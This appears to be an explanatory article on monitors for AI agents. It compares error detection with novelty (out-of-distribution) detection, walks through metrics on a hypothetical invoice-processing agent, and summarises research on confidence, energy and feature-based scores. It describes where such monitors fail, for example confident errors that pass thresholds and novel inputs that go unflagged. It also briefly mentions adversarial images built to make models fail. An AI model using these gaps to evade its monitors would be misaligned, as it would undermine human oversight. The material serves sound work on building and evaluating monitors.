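# Detecting confident errors and detecting novel situations in AI agents

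## The two kinds of failure a monitor must catch

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to carry out a task in steps. It takes in an input, acts on it, then takes in the result and acts again. Agents make mistakes, so developers often pair them with a monitor, which checks the agent's inputs and outputs and stops the work or calls in a person when something looks wrong. Research on such monitors has focused on two tasks. Error detection (also called misclassification detection or failure prediction) means telling a model's wrong outputs from its right ones on the kind of input its developers prepared it for. Novelty detection, which most papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, means telling that kind of input from any other kind. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, which are models that give each input one label from a fixed list.

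A hypothetical agent processes invoices for a wholesaler. It reads the supplier and the amount off each invoice, schedules the payment, and gives every document a confidence score between 0 and 1. The monitor lets the agent act on its own when the score is 0.90 or higher and sends everything else to a clerk. On a routine invoice from a long-standing supplier, the agent misreads 1,150 euros as 7,150. The score is 0.98, so the payment goes out. Later the agent receives a customs declaration, a type of document it has never processed. It treats the declaration as an invoice and tries to pay the declared value of the goods. This time the score is 0.74, so the document goes to the clerk, who catches the error.

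The misread invoice is a confident error, a wrong output whose score is high enough to pass the monitor's threshold. The page itself was ordinary, so a monitor that checks for unusual pages would have passed it too. The customs declaration was unusual, but its low score was partly luck. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. They argue that uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data.

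### Familiar and novel inputs

A familiar (in-distribution) input comes from the same distribution as the data used to train or validate the model, and a novel (out-of-distribution) input comes from a different one. The model can be right or wrong on either kind of input, which gives four cases. The table shows the ideal response to each case for error detection, novelty detection, and failure detection. Failure detection is the combined task of separating correct outputs from everything a monitor should reject.

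| Input | Output | Error detection | Novelty detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar | Wrong | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Novel | Wrong | Outside the task | Flag | Flag |
| Novel | Right | Outside the task | Flag | Accept |

A perfect novelty detector therefore accepts every error on a familiar input, and it also stops the agent in new situations the agent would have handled well. This benign novelty hardly appears in work on classifiers. *RCL*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, for instance, defines failure detection as rejecting errors on known classes along with every input from an unknown class. That makes sense for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, since no label on the list can be right for an input from an unknown class. An agent isn't limited to such a list, so ours could recognise that a customs declaration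 is not a bill and put it aside.

Novelty comes in two forms. An unknown class (semantic shift) is a kind of thing missing from the model's list, like the customs declaration. Under changed conditions (covariate shift), the kind of thing is known but looks different, like an invoice from a new supplier in a layout the agent has not seen before. Researchers disagree about whether changed conditions count as out of distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, treats dog breeds missing from the training set as out of distribution. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on novelty detection for images, treats inputs under changed conditions as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them.

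Whether it does handle them has to be tested, and document classifiers are a real counterpart to the invoice agent. Their standard benchmark, RVL-CDIP, consists of scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories that include invoices. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) adds two test sets. One has 1,002 documents of known types from other sources, mostly newer and created digitally. The other has types outside the 16 categories, such as court filings and sheet music. Six models that labelled 87 to 93 percent of the ordinary test pages correctly got only 56 to 79 percent right on known types from new sources. On the 57 invoices among them, the best model got 86 percent right and the worst got 33 percent. Some pages from new sources are thus benign novelty while others cause real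 failures, so a monitor that treats all such pages alike will be wrong about many of them.

Novel inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) give the example of a classifier for tigers and lions. A leopard is near novelty, because it shares a broader category with the known classes, and an automobile is far novelty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* instead defines near and far by distance in the model's feature space (its internal representation of inputs), while *COOkeD* calls novelty near when only the class is new and far when the conditions have changed as well. By any of these measures, near novelty is harder to detect. It can also lose more money. For the invoice agent, a page of sheet music is far novelty and probably harmless. A credit note is near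 novelty because it looks much like an invoice, but the money is supposed to move in the opposite direction.

### Measuring a detector on ten documents

Detectors almost always work by score and threshold. As Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out the scheme for classifiers, the model gives its answer when the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise, and an ideal score puts every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose the invoice agent handles these ten documents, in order of confidence:

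| No. | Document | Score | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine invoice | 0.99 | Familiar | Right |
| 2 | Routine invoice, amount misread | 0.98 | Familiar | Wrong |
| 3 | Routine invoice | 0.97 | Familiar | Right |
| 4 | Routine invoice | 0.95 | Familiar | Right |
| 5 | Routine invoice | 0.92 | Familiar | Right |
| 6 | New supplier, new layout | 0.88 | Novel | Right |
| 7 | Routine invoice | 0.81 | Familiar | Right |
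| 8 | Customs declaration | 0.74 | Novel | Wrong |
| 9 | Routine invoice | 0.66 | Familiar | Right |
| 10 | Routine invoice, wrong supplier | 0.52 | Familiar | Wrong |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. For error detection, the bad cases are documents 2 and 10, and the good ones are the six familiar documents that the agent read correctly, which makes twelve pairs. Document 10 scores below all six good documents, but document 2 scores below only one, so the detector gets seven pairs right, or 58 percent. For novelty detection, the bad cases are documents 6 and 8, and the good ones are all eight familiar documents, including the two errors. The detector gets 11 of 16 pairs right, or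 69 percent. For failure detection, the bad cases are documents 2, 8 and 10, and the detector gets 14 of 21 pairs right, or 67 percent.

FPR95 is the share of bad cases that pass at the single threshold where 95 percent of good cases pass. In a sample this small, passing 95 percent of the good cases means passing all of them.

| Task | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 58% | 50% |
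| Novelty detection | 69% | 100% |
| Failure detection | 67% | 67% |

This score is better at novelty detection than at error detection when measured by AUROC, but much worse when measured by FPR95. Document 10 causes the discrepancy. In error detection, it is an error that the detector should reject, so its low score is correct. In novelty detection, it is a familiar document that the detector should accept, but accepting it requires lowering the threshold to 0.52, which also lets both novel documents through.

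Two further quantities describe what the user experiences: coverage, the share of cases the monitor accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. At a threshold of 0.90, the monitor accepts five documents, one of them wrong, so coverage is 50 percent and selective risk is 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raises coverage to 70 percent and, in this sample, cuts selective risk to about 14 percent, because the two extra documents are both right. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds, and lower values are better. For ten documents, one can approximate it by calculating the selective risk of accepting the top document, then the top two, and so on down to all ten, and averaging the results. This gives 0.237, which is usually multiplied by 1,000 and reported as 237.

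Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 65 here, because three of the ten outputs are wrong and full coverage includes them. Shin and Kim therefore subtract this optimum and compare detectors on the excess, which is 172 for the invoice agent. Most of that excess comes from the misread invoice. If it had scored 0.50 instead of 0.98, the AURC would have been 79. Confident errors raise AURC sharply because a wrong output near the top of the ranking increases the selective risk at nearly every level of coverage.

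A test set that includes novel inputs needs a rule for scoring them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage over familiar inputs only and counts every accepted novel input as an error. This rule suits inputs from unknown classes, but it would also count an error when the agent correctly pays document 6, the new supplier's invoice.

The choice of good cases matters just as much in practice. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) returned to the two document test sets, using as their score the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its top answer. Five image models separated unknown document types from ordinary test pages with an AUROC of 84 to 89 percent. When Larson and Leach replaced the ordinary pages with known types from new sources, the AUROC fell to between 60 and 66 percent. Two models that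 read only the text of the page fell much less, from 86 and 87 percent to 84. Their explanation is that the image models had learned the look of old scans and gave high confidence to whatever resembled one, so the earlier result partly reflected appearance rather than document type. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a company that receives modern invoices. Even the best of the thirteen trained models in this comparison accepted 59.5 percent of the documents of unknown types at the threshold that kept 95 percent of the documents of known types from new sources.

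### From the reject option to two research fields

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea that a classifier may decline to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rejection rule, which is to decline when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Later work calls this ambiguity rejection. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a model may need it however much data it has: the classes may overlap in the available features, or the true relationship may be too complicated for the chosen type of model.

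Distance rejection, a term the survey takes from a 1993 paper by Dubuisson and Masson, covers inputs that are far from all the training examples. Such inputs occur because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, conditions drift, and attackers build inputs to mislead a model. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers of that period studied the two kinds of rejection together. Neither kind would have stopped the misread invoice, because it was not a close call by the agent's own score and was well within the range of the training data.

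Deep learning brought the pair back in a single experiment. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took MSP, which any neural classifier supplies for free, and tested it on both tasks across images and text. They also tried it on speech, for novelty detection alone. Some of their AUROC figures:

| Training data | Errors | Novel inputs |
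|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | 91% (letters, photographs, noise) |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 96% (scenes, noise) |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87% | 90% (scenes, noise) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 82% | 94% (product reviews, other film reviews) |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | 89% | 75% (posts from 5 other newsgroups) |
| Newspaper text, tagging parts of speech | 96% | 80% (tweets), 61% (weblogs) |

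The probabilities were misleading when taken at face value. The digit classifier's average confidence was 86 percent on its wrong answers and 91 percent on random noise. But right answers tended to score higher still, and a detector only has to rank them above errors and novel inputs. Confidence alone therefore worked fairly well for both tasks. It detected novelty better than errors for the two photograph sets and the film reviews, and the reverse was true for the digits, the newsgroups and the newspaper text. The results were weakest when novel inputs resembled familiar ones, as with unfamiliar newsgroups and weblogs written in a style close to newspaper prose.

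The same paper contains an early sign that novelty detection and failure detection would diverge. Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an abnormality module, an add-on network that learns to tell clean inputs from artificially distorted ones. In one speech experiment, it raised the average AUROC for detecting novelty from 80 to 97 percent. Yet the background noise barely raised the speech model's error rate, which was 29.7 percent on the normal test set and 30.4 percent on the distorted recordings. The module was succeeding at novelty detection by flagging inputs that the model handled about as well as normal ones, so many of its alarms would be false if it were used to detect failures. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the module's results only for novelty detection.

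After 2016, largely separate groups of researchers worked on the two tasks, using separate tests. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers studying error detection used a single dataset and assumed that no novel inputs would appear, while those studying novelty detection typically added a second, very different dataset and did not check whether the model's answers on the first were right. Research on novelty detection divided further, and the 2021 survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* set out to reconcile five neighbouring fields, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition. In March 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues wrote that most work still treats error detection and novelty detection as independent problems.

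A monitor on a working agent must catch both kinds of failure, because the agent receives invoices it may misread alongside unfamiliar documents such as customs declarations. The monitor's builder needs to know whether detectors for the two tasks really differ, which failure matters more, and whether a single signal can detect both.

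## What confidence scores and novelty scores measure

Most of a neural classifier's layers turn the input into features, a long list of numbers that describe it, and the last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the model's answer. Confidence scores usually come from the logits, while novelty scores may use the logits, the features or both.

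### From logits to a confidence score

Suppose the invoice agent begins by sorting each page as an invoice, a payment reminder or a delivery note. For a routine invoice, the logits of the three classes are 6, 3 and 1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. The exponentials are 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum of 426.2 gives probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. MSP is the largest of these, 0.946. Another common score is entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with three classes, 1.10 when they share it equally. For the routine invoice it is 0.23. If an invoice looked much like a reminder and the logits were 6, 5.5 and 1, MSP would fall to 0.62 and entropy would rise to 0.69.

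These numbers track correctness because of how developers train classifiers. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, averaged over the training examples. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) explains that minimising this loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the true ones. Suppose that 70 percent of pages with a certain appearance are invoices and 30 percent are reminders. A model that gives "invoice" a probability of 0.99 on such pages has an average loss of 1.39, while one that gives it 0.70 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. An ideally trained model's MSP would therefore equal the probability that its answer is right, which is the quantity Chow's rejection rule uses.

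Real networks fall short of this ideal. They often classify nearly every training example correctly, and training then lowers the loss further by pushing their probabilities toward 1, even if they would make more mistakes on similar new inputs. For instance, the digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested had high average confidence on the inputs it got wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy training also includes no inputs from outside the training distribution, so the model's probabilities on such inputs depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

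Some researchers therefore train the confidence score itself. Corbière and colleagues note that MSP is by definition the largest probability, so it tends to be high even when the answer is wrong. They propose using the probability of the true class instead. If the classifier mistakes a reminder for an invoice with the probabilities above, MSP is 0.946 but the true-class probability is 0.047. The answer must be right if the true-class probability is above one half, because no other class can have a higher one, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

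The true class is unknown when the model is in use, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to it. They freeze the classifier and feed its features through five more layers, which output a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the true-class probability on the training examples. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers for the confidence task, so the classifier's own answers don't change.

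The method of Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, needs no second network. During training, they record the share c of occasions on which the model classified each example correctly, as a rough measure of how easy the example is. They then add a correctness ranking loss. For two examples with c₁ greater than c₂ and confidence scores κ₁ and κ₂, it is

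max(0, (c₁ − c₂) − (κ₁ − κ₂))

If the model was right 90 percent of the time on one image and 60 percent of the time on another, the loss is zero only when the first image's confidence is at least 0.3 higher. Training with this loss on CIFAR-10 improved the overall ranking, cutting the AURC of ResNet110, a 110-layer image network, from 9.1 to 6.0. FPR95 fell only from 40.4 to 38.8 percent, which is within the variation between training runs, so about as many errors as before passed at the FPR95 threshold.

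Moon and colleagues distinguish ranking from calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On a dataset split evenly between two classes, a model that gives every input a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help detect errors because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

### Why confident errors pass the threshold

A threshold catches an error only if the error scores below it. In the ten-document example, the misread invoice ranked second with a score of 0.98. Any threshold high enough to reject it would also have rejected six of the seven documents that the agent handled correctly.

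*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such errors are when MSP is the score. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of right answers, 43 percent of ResNet110's errors passed on CIFAR-10 and 66 percent on CIFAR-100. The network classified 94.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so in 10,000 images it would make about 570 errors, and about 247 would pass. The monitor would lower the error rate from 5.7 percent of all answers to 2.7 percent of accepted answers (the selective risk). On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 73.3 percent, the same calculation gives a drop from 26.7 to about 20 percent. Two other networks did better, but 30 and 39 percent of their errors passed on CIFAR-10, and 57 and 63 percent on CIFAR-100.

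Zhu and colleagues explain a confident error as an input whose features fall in a region crowded with examples of the wrong class. The last layer receives features typical of that class, so rescaling the score won't help. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point formally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compare a real ranking with a perfect one, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one, and divide the gap into several parts. Bayes noise is the part due to inputs that don't determine their label, which even the best possible model would sometimes get wrong. Approximation error comes from a model that is too simple for the task. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score ranks some inputs the model is likely to get wrong above others it is likely to get right.

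Recalibration barely reduces ranking error, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same inputs accepted at any given coverage. If the wholesaler halved every score in the ten-document example, the misread invoice would still rank second. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, scores based on richer features or on several diverse models closed more of the gap than recalibration did.

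Catching the remaining errors therefore requires information that the original score lacks, such as the output of a separately built model. If a second model reads 1,150 euros on the invoice where the first read 7,150, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, even though both are confident. This only works when the models make different mistakes, and two models trained on the same data may well misread a smudged digit in the same way.

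Learned failure predictors such as ConfidNet can detect signs of error in the features that MSP does not use, but they need errors to learn from. Zhu and colleagues point out that networks with high training accuracy make few or no errors on their training data. In their comparison on VGG-16, an older network, a predictor that estimates the true-class probability missed only slightly fewer errors than MSP, 45 percent instead of 49 on CIFAR-10 and 63 percent instead of 67 on CIFAR-100.

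An external check can use facts that the model didn't use in its answer. The wholesaler could compare the amount with the purchase order, or add up the line items on the invoice and compare the sum with the total. Either check would have stopped the 7,150-euro payment, whatever its score.

### Novelty scores based on logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but some novelty scores use it. In the previous section, the customs declaration had a low confidence score partly by luck. Suppose it instead produces logits of 3, 0 and −2, each 3 lower than those of the routine invoice. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are the same as the invoice's and MSP is again 0.946.

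Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that preserves the level. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

and a higher energy indicates a more novel input. For the routine invoice, E is −log 426.2, or −6.05. For the customs declaration it is −3.05. A simpler relative is the maximum logit, which is 6 for the invoice and 3 for the declaration. The table adds the invoice that looks like a reminder, and gives energy with its sign reversed so that higher numbers mean more familiar.

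| Page | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 6, 3, 1 | 0.946 | 0.23 | 6 | 6.05 |
| Invoice resembling a reminder | 6, 5.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 6 | 6.48 |
| Customs declaration | 3, 0, −2 | 0.946 | 0.23 | 3 | 3.05 |

Unlike MSP, energy separates the declaration from both invoices. But it ranks the ambiguous invoice as the most familiar page, because a second large logit adds to the sum. This ranking is reasonable for novelty detection, since the page is an invoice, but wrong for error detection, since the classifier is more likely to misclassify this page than the other invoice.

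Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For the routine invoice, this is −6.05 + 6, or −0.05. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two differences partly cancel in the sum. In an example from their paper, a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and a novel picture of a house number had 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

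They also argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of familiar examples. Training tends to do this but isn't guaranteed to, because adding the same constant to all three logits changes the energy without changing the cross-entropy loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine the energy level that the score relies on.

### Novelty scores based on features

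A more basic limit of logit scores is that the last layer responds only to certain directions in feature space. An input can differ from the training data in the other directions without changing the logits. *CORE*, a 2026 paper on novelty detection, describes this as a blind spot of all logit-based methods. Feature-based scores measure distance directly in feature space.

Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features z with the average features μₖ of each class k and takes the smallest distance:

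minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The covariance matrix S records how much the features of training examples vary around their class average, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which they vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features of invoices have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A page 2 units from the average gets a score of 1 if it differs only along the first feature, and 16 if it differs only along the second.

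A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example, and requires no assumption about the shape of a class. With k = 10, a page counts as familiar when at least ten training pages lie close to it. Computing the score requires storing the features of the training set, or a sample of them, and searching them for every new input.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine both sources of information. Their method has three steps:

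1. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, which together span the principal space. The residual is the length of the part of an input's features that lies outside this space.
2. It multiplies the residual by a constant α, which makes the average result over the training examples equal to the average maximum logit.
3. It adds the result to the list of logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and applies softmax. The probability of this virtual class is the novelty score.

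If the average residual is 2 and the average maximum logit is 6, then α is 3. A routine invoice with logits of 6, 3 and 1 and an average residual gets a virtual logit of 6 and a score of 0.49. A page with the same logits and a residual of 3 gets a virtual logit of 9 and a score of 0.95, so the method can detect a novel page that any score based only on logits would miss. Wang and colleagues show that the score ranks inputs in the same order as the scaled residual plus the energy.

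Density models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features and use the negative logarithm of the resulting density as the score. They explain that, at the usual threshold, MSP flags a novel input only if it lies closer to a boundary between classes than 95 percent of the training data, while density flags any input outside the clusters of training data. Other researchers apply density models to whole images, using generative models that can also produce new images.

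### Uncertainty and distance are not novelty

Li and colleagues argue that all these scores measure the wrong thing for detecting novel inputs. Logit scores measure uncertainty about the label, and feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Either quantity can be low for a novel input and high for a familiar one, and training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn the differences that would distinguish a new class.

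The simplest demonstration uses a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95 percent accurate on those classes. When the classifier was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two animals occupied almost the same part of feature space.

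To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel inputs. The familiar inputs came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the novel ones came from three other datasets. Even the oracle failed to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of related pictures outside the 1,000 classes. This result shows a limit only for linear methods, and a more flexible method might extract more from the same features, although Li and colleagues treat the shortfall as an error that no feature-based method can remove.

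Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used examples of the novel inputs to choose the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and photographs of plants and animals. A developer therefore can't choose the right directions in advance without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

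Logit scores can mistake familiar images for novel ones and novel images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and models are more uncertain about them than about other familiar images. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60 percent. Models were also so confident about novel pictures of striped textures that every logit score performed close to chance. When the MSP threshold accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 66.5 percent of novel ones across 14 models and three sets of novel images.

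False alarms in novelty detection matter less to a monitor that must also catch errors. A photograph with several objects may be a false alarm for novelty, but a classifier may well get it wrong. Similarly, an unfamiliar input that passes as familiar is not necessarily a missed error. In one of the language experiments, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and about 95 percent of sentence pairs drawn from image captions passed as familiar. The model may have handled many of these correctly, since they have the same three possible answers as the training data. Between 83 and 88 percent of sentence pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset also passed.

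### Attempts to repair the scores

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies and found that each helps in some conditions. The most obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of score. Adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP improved on either score alone for some models on the texture pictures, but had no clear advantage on the other two sets. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either. When a novel input has nearly the same features as a familiar one, it also has nearly the same logits, so combining the scores does not help distinguish them.

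Outlier exposure adds outside images to the training set and teaches the model to assign equal probability to every class for each of them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved the detection of most kinds of unknown class but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside images. It also cut the model's accuracy under changed conditions, a form of benign novelty, by more than 10 percent. A monitored agent trained this way would need more help in situations it might otherwise have managed alone.

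*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when developers train the energy score with outside examples, its ideal solution is equivalent to that of a classifier that separates the training data from those examples. Such a score therefore measures a form of novelty, not only label uncertainty. However, the novel inputs an agent meets may still be unlike the examples its developers collected.

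Adding an "anything else" class carries the same risk. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as outside its classes because they resemble cups, but it failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger models and more training data helped, but slowly. With the largest model in the study, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points short of perfect. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that higher accuracy on familiar images generally went with better novelty detection, although the pattern became less regular above 75 percent accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which covers 56 models and 21 detectors, concludes that the relationship does not hold in general. It varied with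 the training method, so a developer can't assume that a more accurate classifier will allow better novelty detection.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs to know how much more probable an input is under the novel distribution than under the familiar one. Density models seem better suited to the task because they estimate the training distribution itself, but that supplies only half of the ratio. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel data follow an identical curve centred on 2. The true density of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although 2 is far more likely to be novel, and its AUROC is 85.5 percent. A false model centred far to the left assigns higher novelty scores to larger numbers throughout, and its AUROC approaches 92.1 percent. A better description of the familiar data can thus make a worse detector. The same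 happened with real features. As they replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one, the fit to ImageNet got worse and the detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### Published responses

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes Li and colleagues' argument as complementary to his own results. He began with a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 33 percent, well below chance. Memos were mistakenly used as the novel class in the test. They were already in the training data, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After he removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91 percent. Some apparent failures of novelty detection therefore come from flaws in a benchmark rather than limits of the method.

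After correcting the mistake, though, he found the same gap as Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to labelled novel examples separated novel from familiar examples with an AUROC between 87 and 100 percent, and no detector without such examples matched it. The information needed to separate them was present, but fitting a detector only to familiar data did not identify which part of that information to use.

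In other fields, the features may not even contain the information needed to detect novelty. *MOOD* (2026) tests novelty detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to novel examples had a median AUROC within one point of chance. Classifiers given such examples averaged only 54 percent, so selecting features better would have helped little.

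Both kinds of score work better when novel inputs look nothing like familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as novel inputs. Entropy alone reached an average AUROC of 88.4 percent. They explain that a deep network's later layers filter for the features that distinguish the known classes. An unrelated image tends to produce weaker features or unusual combinations of them, and both usually lower the model's confidence. Their density score reached 92.6 percent, and they attribute the shortfall from 100 percent to novel and familiar images with overlapping features. Both scores came close to 100 percent with a network pre-trained on a large and varied collection of images, but the task was to distinguish very different images, such as satellite images from pets and flowers. These results concern far novelty, whereas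 the strongest evidence of Li and colleagues concerns near novelty. The wholesaler's monitor would therefore be more likely to detect sheet music than credit notes.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds, which at first seem to match the two tasks. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has no clear answer, and more training examples would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe. In principle, more data of the right kind would remove it.

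To measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, developers need several plausible models, such as an ensemble of networks trained from different starting points. The entropy of their average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part, which measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models classify a page as an invoice or a reminder. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one is certain of "invoice" and the other of "reminder", the average prediction and total entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic. MSP, computed on the average prediction, is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

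Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect novel inputs, though it may seem natural to use it for this and aleatoric uncertainty for detecting errors. As a model trains on more familiar data, its parameters become more certain and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but novel inputs remain just as possible. They tested this with a simple classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that learned a distribution over the weights of its last layer. Novelty detection got worse with more training data, until it was about as good as with a single set of weights.

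The experiment fits the argument well because familiar data can almost completely determine the weights of one linear layer. Familiar data constrains the weights of a large network less. Two large networks can give the same outputs on every familiar input and different outputs on an unfamiliar one, such as a customs declaration, so an ensemble may keep some of its ability to detect novelty even with unlimited familiar data. Training doesn't ensure this, because the networks may also extrapolate in the same way.

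The first half of the scheme also has gaps. Aleatoric uncertainty covers errors on ambiguous inputs, but a model can also fail on a type of invoice it has seldom seen, because it lacks knowledge about a familiar distribution. The approximation error that Rabanser and Papernot describe comes from neither ambiguity nor a lack of knowledge. If every model in an ensemble is too simple for the task in the same way, they can all confidently give the same wrong answer. The misread invoice could be such a case. The amount was clear to a human reader, and an ensemble of similar models might have read 7,150 euros every time.

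## What happens when detectors are tested on both tasks

Before 2022, researchers rarely compared confidence scores and novelty scores on the same failures. Two papers from that year did so for image classifiers. Both assume that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs and that novelty detection is a proxy for this. They found that good performance at novelty detection is a poor guide to how well a monitor stops wrong outputs.

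### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. A perfect monitor would accept everything inside the scope and reject everything else. Because the scope differs from the training distribution, a novelty detector accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and rejects novel inputs that the model gets right. For the wholesaler, the missed errors cost money and the needless rejections waste a clerk's time.

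The scope is also easier to define than the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. There is no obvious step at which the images become novel, but at every step one can check whether the classifier labelled an image correctly.

Guérin and colleagues ran experiments on 54 scenarios. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as familiar data. They paired each dataset with nine novel sets and tested every pair on two network architectures. Three of the nine sets contained unknown classes. Three contained the familiar test images, brightened, blurred or pixelated to represent changed conditions. The last three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model fail.

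Before testing real monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every novel input and accepts every familiar one. They measured its recall, the share of the model's errors that it rejects, and its precision, the share of its rejections that are errors. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors in at least half of them. Its precision was perfect in these scenarios because a classifier cannot label an unknown class correctly. Both recall and precision were lower under changed conditions and adversarial attack.

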